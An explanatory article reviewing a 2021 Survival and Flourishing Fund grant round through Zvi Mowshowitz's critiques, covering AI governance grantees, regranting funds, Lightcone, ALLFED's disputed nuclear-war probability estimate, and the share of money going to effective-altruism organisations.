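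According to its current profile on the donation site Every.org, *Ai Objectives Institute*, the institute hopes to use "broad public input, free markets and scalable cooperation" to put human objectives at the centre of AI and the economy. The wording suggests that the institute took the criticism seriously, or at least got better at explaining itself.

Despite Mowshowitz's objection, SFF recommended further grants to the institute of $492,000 in the first half of 2023, $538,000 in 2024 and $312,000 in 2026. Including the 2021 grant, the total is $1,827,000. The institute used different hosts in 2021 and 2023, and has received grants directly since gaining charitable status in 2024. It kept finding supporters, but since the process never required a majority, most Recommenders may not have disagreed with Mowshowitz.

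### AI governance and the small grants

Mowshowitz complained that several AI governance applicants seemed to be producing the same paper, though he may or may not have meant this round's grantees. The paper models AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players can take safety precautions or skip them. Each player does better by skipping them, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if both skip them than if neither does. The paper then shows that the game can end badly and recommends some kind of response, perhaps regulation.

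He could see one defence of such work, that officials might listen only after researchers had written the right paper, in the right tone, for each of twenty different audiences. He didn't dismiss this completely, but expected nothing important to come of it. He named no organisations, partly because he had spent little time on each and didn't want others to repeat a judgment that might be mistaken.

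The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began about ten years ago as a research group at Oxford. In early 2021, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave it $270,000 and still listed it under the university's Future of Humanity Institute. By the second half of the year, GovAI was independent, with the Centre for Effective Altruism as its host, and the fund gave it $591,000. GovAI aimed to reduce risk from AI by doing research that governments and AI companies could use, and by training people who would later work for them.

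GovAI reports that its research team grew from 11 to 17 people in 2025, and that a record 74 people took part in its three-month fellowships, with groups in Washington and London. It says former participants went on to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute. It also says its researchers were increasingly asked for advice by AI companies writing safety policies and governments writing public policy.

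Some of the research is also more specific than the papers Mowshowitz complained about. In one report, GovAI's Luca Righetti estimated how much AI could increase the risk of bioterrorism. He found that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1% if AI enabled an extra 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack. That increase is equivalent to about 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed the report and arrived at similar middle estimates, though all were very uncertain.

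In another project, specialists and forecasters predicted when language models would reach certain biological capabilities. The models had already passed thresholds that the experts had not expected them to reach until after 2030. GovAI has also proposed a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, and worked out how outsiders could check whether AI companies follow their own safety policies.

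This makes it plausible that governance papers can reach people with power. It's harder to say whether the advice changed any decision, and the report, which GovAI wrote partly for its donors, contains little evidence that it did. GovAI also now works on much more than existential risk. In 2025, for example, it tested AI tools for lawyers and compared the cost of data centres in the United States and the United Arab Emirates. Garfinkel wants decision-makers to protect the public, but also to ensure that valuable AI systems are developed quickly and adopted widely. Some of SFF's other grantees, such as PauseAI, want development to stop.

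GovAI's support from SFF has been uneven. It received $121,000 in all of 2023 and nothing from the main round of 2024. SFF offered it $60,000 plus $696,000 in matching money in 2025, and $552,000 plus $274,000 in 2026. GovAI plans to expand in Washington and to train people for careers outside research and policy.

The three smallest grants came to $247,000, about 6% of the money for AI grants. AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into small teams that work on a research project for a few months. Mowshowitz was sceptical of such "field building" in general, because it can fill a field with people doing shallow work, but he didn't mention the camp. SFF did not fund the camp again until 2025. In 2026 the camp received $227,000 and a matching pledge of $28,000.

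Modeling Cooperation builds computer models of competition between AI developers, a subject close to that of the papers Mowshowitz found repetitive. SFF has given it modest amounts since 2019, most recently $108,000 in 2026. Convergence Analysis hosted both Modeling Cooperation and Research on AI and International Relations, which received $34,000, the smallest grant of the round, and does not appear on SFF's list again.

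## The grants to other funds, community infrastructure, disaster preparedness and science

The other eight organisations were to receive $5,578,000, or 58% of the round. Three of them planned to use their share, 40% of the $5,578,000, to make grants of their own.

| Organisation | Recommended | Legal recipient | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund | $1,417,000 | Centre for Effective Altruism | Small grants, mostly for AI safety |
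| Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters | $979,000 | Players Philanthropy Fund | Food supplies after a global catastrophe |
| Alpenglow | $885,000 | Centre for Effective Altruism | Policy advice on extreme risks |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $880,000 | Center for Applied Rationality | Offices and services for AI safety researchers |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | $699,000 | Centre for Effective Altruism USA | Grants to strengthen the EA community |
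| New Science | $500,000 | New Science Research | New ways of supporting scientists |
| Emergent Ventures India | $115,000 | Mercatus Center | Grants to talented individuals |
| European Biostasis Foundation | $103,000 | European Biostasis Foundation | Research on preserving bodies at very low temperatures |

### Why one fund would pay another

Regranting means giving money to a fund that passes it on in smaller grants. The Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund together received $2,116,000. Both belong to EA Funds, a platform that collects donations and has managers choose the recipients.

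A fund that takes applications all year can assess hundreds of requests for $5,000, which six Recommenders with a few hours to spare can't do. In Mowshowitz's summary of the argument, such funds use cheaper labour, make smaller grants and find things the Recommenders had no time to evaluate. He also thought that funding individuals, if done well, was far better than funding organisations.

EA Funds made a fuller case in 2026, when it launched a new fund for AI. It argued that a first grant of $25,000 often determines whether a pilot project happens, and that many large funders don't make grants that small. It also argued that donors who look for projects themselves tend to find the most visible ones, which need the money least. EA Funds expects most early grants to achieve little or nothing, so its case depends on an occasional large success.

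Mowshowitz nevertheless strongly disliked making grants to fund other people's grantmaking. He doubted that these funds should be short of money, and suspected that some regranters would choose less well than SFF. He also worried about self-dealing and double-counting. If EA funds gave money to other EA funds, whose purpose was to expand EA, the result might be "a giant circle of nothing". Easy money can also change how promising people behave, because they learn to look promising.

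The EA Infrastructure Fund bothered Mowshowitz most, since "infrastructure" here largely meant building up EA itself. He had accidentally helped bring the grant about when a question he asked at a meeting clarified the matter for another Recommender, who then funded it at this level. He thought the amount was overkill, but admitted that he would need to look into the fund more closely to be sure.

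In *EA Infrastructure Fund*, the fund's managers (Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues) tentatively concluded that their decisions from May to August 2021 were broadly correct. The executive director of EA Funds made a quick spot check and thought very few grants fell below the bar. Both checks came from inside EA Funds, so they do little to address a worry about insiders.

### What the Long-Term Future Fund bought

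The Long-Term Future Fund publicly described most of its grants. *May 2021*, published by the fund, lists 27 grants with a median of $42,000. *July 2021*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, covers the next 18, and *Long-Term Future Fund*, also by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, covers August to December. The AI figures below depend on a judgment about which grants count as AI grants.

| Payout report | Total | Grantees | For AI safety and governance |
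|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | $1,651,000 | 27 | $1,026,000 (62%) |
| July 2021 | $982,000 | 18 | $713,000 (73%) |
| December 2021 | $2,082,000 | 34 | at least $1,037,000 (50%) |

Overall, about three-fifths of the money went to AI. SFF's $1,417,000 arrived at the end of the year, so it probably paid mainly for grants in 2022. If the fund divided it the same way, about $840,000 would have gone to AI, raising the AI share of SFF's round from 42% to about 51%.

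Many of the grants supported one person for a few months. A physics graduate got $4,800 to study how quickly AI might advance once it reached a critical point. The AI researcher John Wentworth, whom Mowshowitz counted among the fund's clear successes, got $35,000 in the spring. The largest grant in the December report, $305,000, paid for a summer fellowship to bring people from other disciplines into alignment research.

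Adam Gleave, one of the managers, explained how he valued a grant to a doctoral student who wanted help paying for things such as cleaning and home office equipment. He estimated that $20,000 a year would buy between two and eight extra hours of work a week, which works out to $50 to $200 an hour. He would be very excited to pay $50 for an hour of a typical junior AI safety researcher's time, but would lean against paying $200, so he could not tell from his estimate whether the grant was a bargain or slightly too expensive.

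The managers also shared Mowshowitz's worry about incentives. The fund awarded $250,000 for a student's biology degree in California, and Asya Bergal, the fund's chair, wrote that paying for undergraduate degrees was unusually likely to attract people who pretend to be interested in a priority cause.

The reports show a small overlap between the Long-Term Future Fund's grants and SFF's direct grants. In 2021 the fund supported work at four organisations that SFF also funded directly: $177,000 to set up the Centre for the Governance of AI as an independent organisation, $85,000 to AI Safety Camp, $48,000 to the Center for Human-Compatible AI and $3,600 for a student's project at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters. Together these grants were about 7% of what the fund gave away. Most of the rest went to people and projects that SFF would have struggled to find, although many of them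 already had contacts in EA or AI safety.

The fund may not have needed SFF's money. Bergal and colleagues report that it also received $2,583,000 from Open Philanthropy, a much larger grant-maker financed mainly by Dustin Moskovitz. The two grants add up to exactly $4 million, so Open Philanthropy may have topped up SFF's contribution to reach a target. In that case, a smaller grant from SFF would have cost Open Philanthropy more.

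Longterm Wiki's *Effective Altruism Funds — Regranting Support* records $7,783,000 from Open Philanthropy over two years for this fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund. If that total includes the $2,583,000, the remaining $5.2 million was for the EA Infrastructure Fund, over seven times SFF's grant.

### The later history of the two funds

The Long-Term Future Fund closed in 2026, after making more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million since 2017. Its departing head gives several reasons in the fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. Other funders had started making many AI safety grants, and the managers had work they thought more valuable. The grants he was most excited about had also often caused legal trouble or reputational risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism. He chose not to hand the name to a new team because he thought the fund's record mostly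 reflected the judgment of particular people.

About $0.9 million of the remaining money went to start its successor, the Transformative AI Fund. The managers kept control of the other $2.8 million or so, and planned to distribute much of it through Lightcone Commons, a new platform from their fellow manager Habryka. Lightcone waived its fees to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, but a commenter replied that the bigger problem was that, in such a small field, many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them.

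The EA Infrastructure Fund still exists. *EA Funds and CEA are merging* (calebp, Robinson and Howie, 2025) announced that EA Funds would become part of the Centre for Effective Altruism. In spring 2026, EA Funds was looking for a full-time head of the Infrastructure Fund, who would work out where the fund could add the most value.

### Access to government and offices for researchers

Alpenglow, now the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, advised British policymakers on extreme risks. The EA Forum's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience* describes it as an independent think tank that works with governments on AI and biosecurity, including laboratory leaks, bioweapons and AI systems that behave in unintended ways.

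Mowshowitz thought people should be deeply sceptical whenever they conclude that the best way to do good is to give people like themselves more money or power. When a commenter asked why, he answered that seeking power changes people's habits, values and associates, so they may no longer want to use it as they first intended. He thought this could happen well before anyone made power their main goal.

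Alpenglow was his best example of an exception. It had a solid case that it was getting access for people who would use that access well, and he saw relatively little danger of corruption or waste. He still thought SFF had paid more than its fair share, since other funders were available.

Two other applicants, neither of which received funding, wanted to persuade rich people to give, one by approaching company founders and the other heirs. Mowshowitz objected to the plans on moral grounds and was glad they were rejected, but he was unhappy about the reason. As he read the discussion, most of his colleagues did not share his objection, and the plans failed because the expected return was too low.

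Mowshowitz expected new money for Lightcone Infrastructure to pay for something other than LessWrong. Lightcone wanted to give AI safety researchers offices, meals, a place to meet and staff to handle errands. Mowshowitz had seen projects and communities fail over small practical problems that a little money could have solved. He was recused from the decision and warned readers not to treat him as objective.

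One commenter compared the plan to lifelong fellowships at Oxford and Cambridge, which gave academics comfortable rooms, free food and good company. Some fellows wrote books and others did almost nothing for decades. Another commenter asked whether Lightcone was the kind of project Mowshowitz had warned about, a community of people like himself, and by his own description it was. The case for it therefore depends on whether Lightcone could pick people who would use the extra time well. On that point, Mowshowitz offered general experience rather than evidence.

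By 2026 Lightcone was distributing money as well as receiving it. The Long-Term Future Fund reports that the first round of Lightcone Commons was expected to give away $15 million to $25 million, at least one and a half times as much as SFF-2021-H2.

### Food after a nuclear war

A large nuclear war could set cities on fire and send enough smoke into the upper atmosphere to block sunlight for years. Crops would fail even in countries that were not bombed. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) looks for cheap ways to keep people alive through such a "nuclear winter", using foods that people could produce quickly and on a large scale.

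Mowshowitz thought ALLFED had noticed a neglected problem and was working on the practical side of it. His rough calculation suggested the grant was a very good investment. Several other applicants, including one that proposed a show called *Radioactive Road Tripping*, wanted to prevent nuclear war, but he saw no sign that their plans would make it less likely.

Other Recommenders wondered whether ALLFED could grow, whether its foods would work, or whether it should now leave the field to professional academics. Mowshowitz rejected the last idea because he expected academics to produce more expensive solutions that would be harder to use in a crisis. He regretted that nobody had investigated the technology properly.

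The Long-Term Future Fund had paid $27,000 for island research led by Nick Wilson, a professor of public health in New Zealand. According to Bergal and colleagues' summary of the findings, some places could probably feed their people through a nuclear winter, but a severe loss of trade could still threaten their technological society.

### The dispute over the odds of war

The most serious complaint was about honesty. ALLFED's estimate of its impact depended on the yearly probability of nuclear war. According to Mowshowitz, ALLFED had surveyed a range of probabilities, averaged them and used the average for every future year. Somebody told ALLFED this was wrong, but it did not change the figure.

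A simple example shows the problem. Suppose the yearly risk is either 20% or 1%, and both are equally likely. The average is 10.5%. If that risk stays constant for ten years, the chance of at least one war is:

1 − (1 − 0.105)¹⁰ ≈ 67%

But the true risk is one of the two original numbers. At 20% a year, the ten-year risk is 89%, and at 1% it is just under 10%. The correct answer is the average of those two results:

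½[1 − 0.8¹⁰] + ½[1 − 0.99¹⁰] ≈ 49%

The constant figure is too high because each peaceful year is evidence for the lower risk. After one year without war, the estimate for the next year should fall from 10.5% to 9.5%. After ten years it should be about 3%. (The LessWrong commenter who proposed this example gave 45% as the correct answer, apparently through a slip in the arithmetic.)

The error matters much less when the risks are small. If the annual risk is equally likely to be 2% or 0.1%, the constant method gives a ten-year risk of 10.0%, and the correct method gives 9.6%. The same commenter thought that decades without nuclear war had already ruled out the most alarming estimates, so holding the risk constant for another few decades was fairly harmless.

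ALLFED at first denied that it had made a mistake. It said its figure came from a "fault tree", a model that breaks an accidental war into steps, such as a false alarm, a more serious alert and a decision to launch. For steps that had never happened, the model already accounted for the lack of past cases. For instance, if none of eight serious alerts had led to a launch, this method would put the chance of a launch after the next alert at one in ten. ALLFED argued that lowering the result again because there had been no war would count the same evidence twice.

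This was a good answer to the charge that ALLFED had ignored the past, but it did not address the commenter's point that the estimate should keep falling if future years are also peaceful.

ALLFED also argued that its figure left out deliberate attacks and wars involving China, so the total risk might be higher. Its conclusion that preparing food was worthwhile would hold unless three to five of the most important assumptions were pessimistic at once.

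After Mowshowitz published his account, David Denkenberger of ALLFED spent several hours on the phone with him working through the problem. ALLFED then lowered its estimate to reflect the years since its data ended, and modeled the risk as declining in future years. It chose not to add the missing kinds of war, which would have raised the estimate again. In the revised model, food preparedness was still highly competitive with work on the safety of artificial general intelligence. Mowshowitz was satisfied, and concluded that ALLFED had failed to understand the error rather than acted in bad faith.

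Even before that, he had penalised ALLFED only moderately. He argued that funders demand impressive impact figures and so share the blame when applicants produce them. He also thought that Recommenders who criticised ALLFED for keeping the number might equally have criticised it for admitting that the number was inflated. Most of the group agreed to fund ALLFED anyway, but he believed the dispute had cost it a substantial amount. The correction came too late to affect the grant, which was still the third largest of the round.

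### The science grants

Mowshowitz judged the other science projects as he had judged Ought, by whether they would help people do something new. He was optimistic enough about New Science to support it. He turned down SocialMinds, a Carnegie Mellon University project, because he wasn't convinced its team could carry it out. He also turned down PrivateARPA, but he had lost his notes on it and feared he had relied too much on other people's impressions.

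The European Biostasis Foundation studies cryopreservation, or cooling a body after death in the hope that future medicine can revive it. Mowshowitz liked that it was testing which techniques worked. He also accepted its argument that people who might live to see the distant future would care more about it. He noticed a similar effect on himself after signing up with Alcor, an American cryonics organisation, though one person's impression is only slight evidence. He admitted that weak competition had helped the foundation, and felt he should have been able to find something better.

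In a comment on *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), he wrote that SFF now had more money, better tools and much better funding opportunities.

Emergent Ventures India, which Mowshowitz had himself recruited to apply, was also a regranting programme. It belongs to a family of grants started by the economist Tyler Cowen, whom Mowshowitz considered very good at spotting talented people and making them more ambitious. He also liked that the programme had developed outside EA, and found it absurd that such a programme could be short of money. His objection to regranting was therefore mostly about who chose the recipients and what they rewarded.

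Some attractive ideas did not fit the round. The economist Robin Hanson had proposals for prediction markets, where people bet on future events, but had nobody ready to run them. The Charter Cities Institute promotes new cities with better laws. Mowshowitz most wanted such cities to allow "challenge trials", in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, but the institute told him it wasn't pursuing this. He praised its honesty but did not fund it.

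### How much went to EA organisations

Mowshowitz wrote that most of the money went to organisations with explicit EA branding in the titles of their applications, among which he included Lightcone. SFF's figures support him if the count covers these six:

| Organisation | Recommended |
|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund | $1,417,000 |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | $1,218,000 |
| Alpenglow | $885,000 |
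| Lightcone Infrastructure | $880,000 |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | $699,000 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | $591,000 |
| Total | $5,690,000 (59%) |

Lightcone is the most doubtful entry, since neither its name nor its host's name refers to EA. Without it, the total is $4,810,000, which is still a majority, but by only $5,500.

The EA branding comes mostly from the hosts' names. Of the six, only the EA Infrastructure Fund has EA in its own name, and it received 7% of the round. The others in the narrower count qualify because the Centre for Effective Altruism or the Effective Altruism Foundation was to receive their money, but a host's name is a poor guide to a project's ideas.

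The count also misses organisations with EA connections but neutral names. ALLFED, for example, compares its cost-effectiveness with that of AI safety, which is a very EA way to argue for a grant. Including ALLFED would bring the share to 69%.

These percentages are not enough to tell whether the Recommenders favoured EA. That would require knowing how many EA and non-EA groups applied, how much they asked for and how good their plans were, but SFF published only the successful applicants. Mowshowitz's account of the discussions is more direct evidence. He wrote that the other Recommenders largely reasoned in EA terms, and that only one of them shared many of his concerns.
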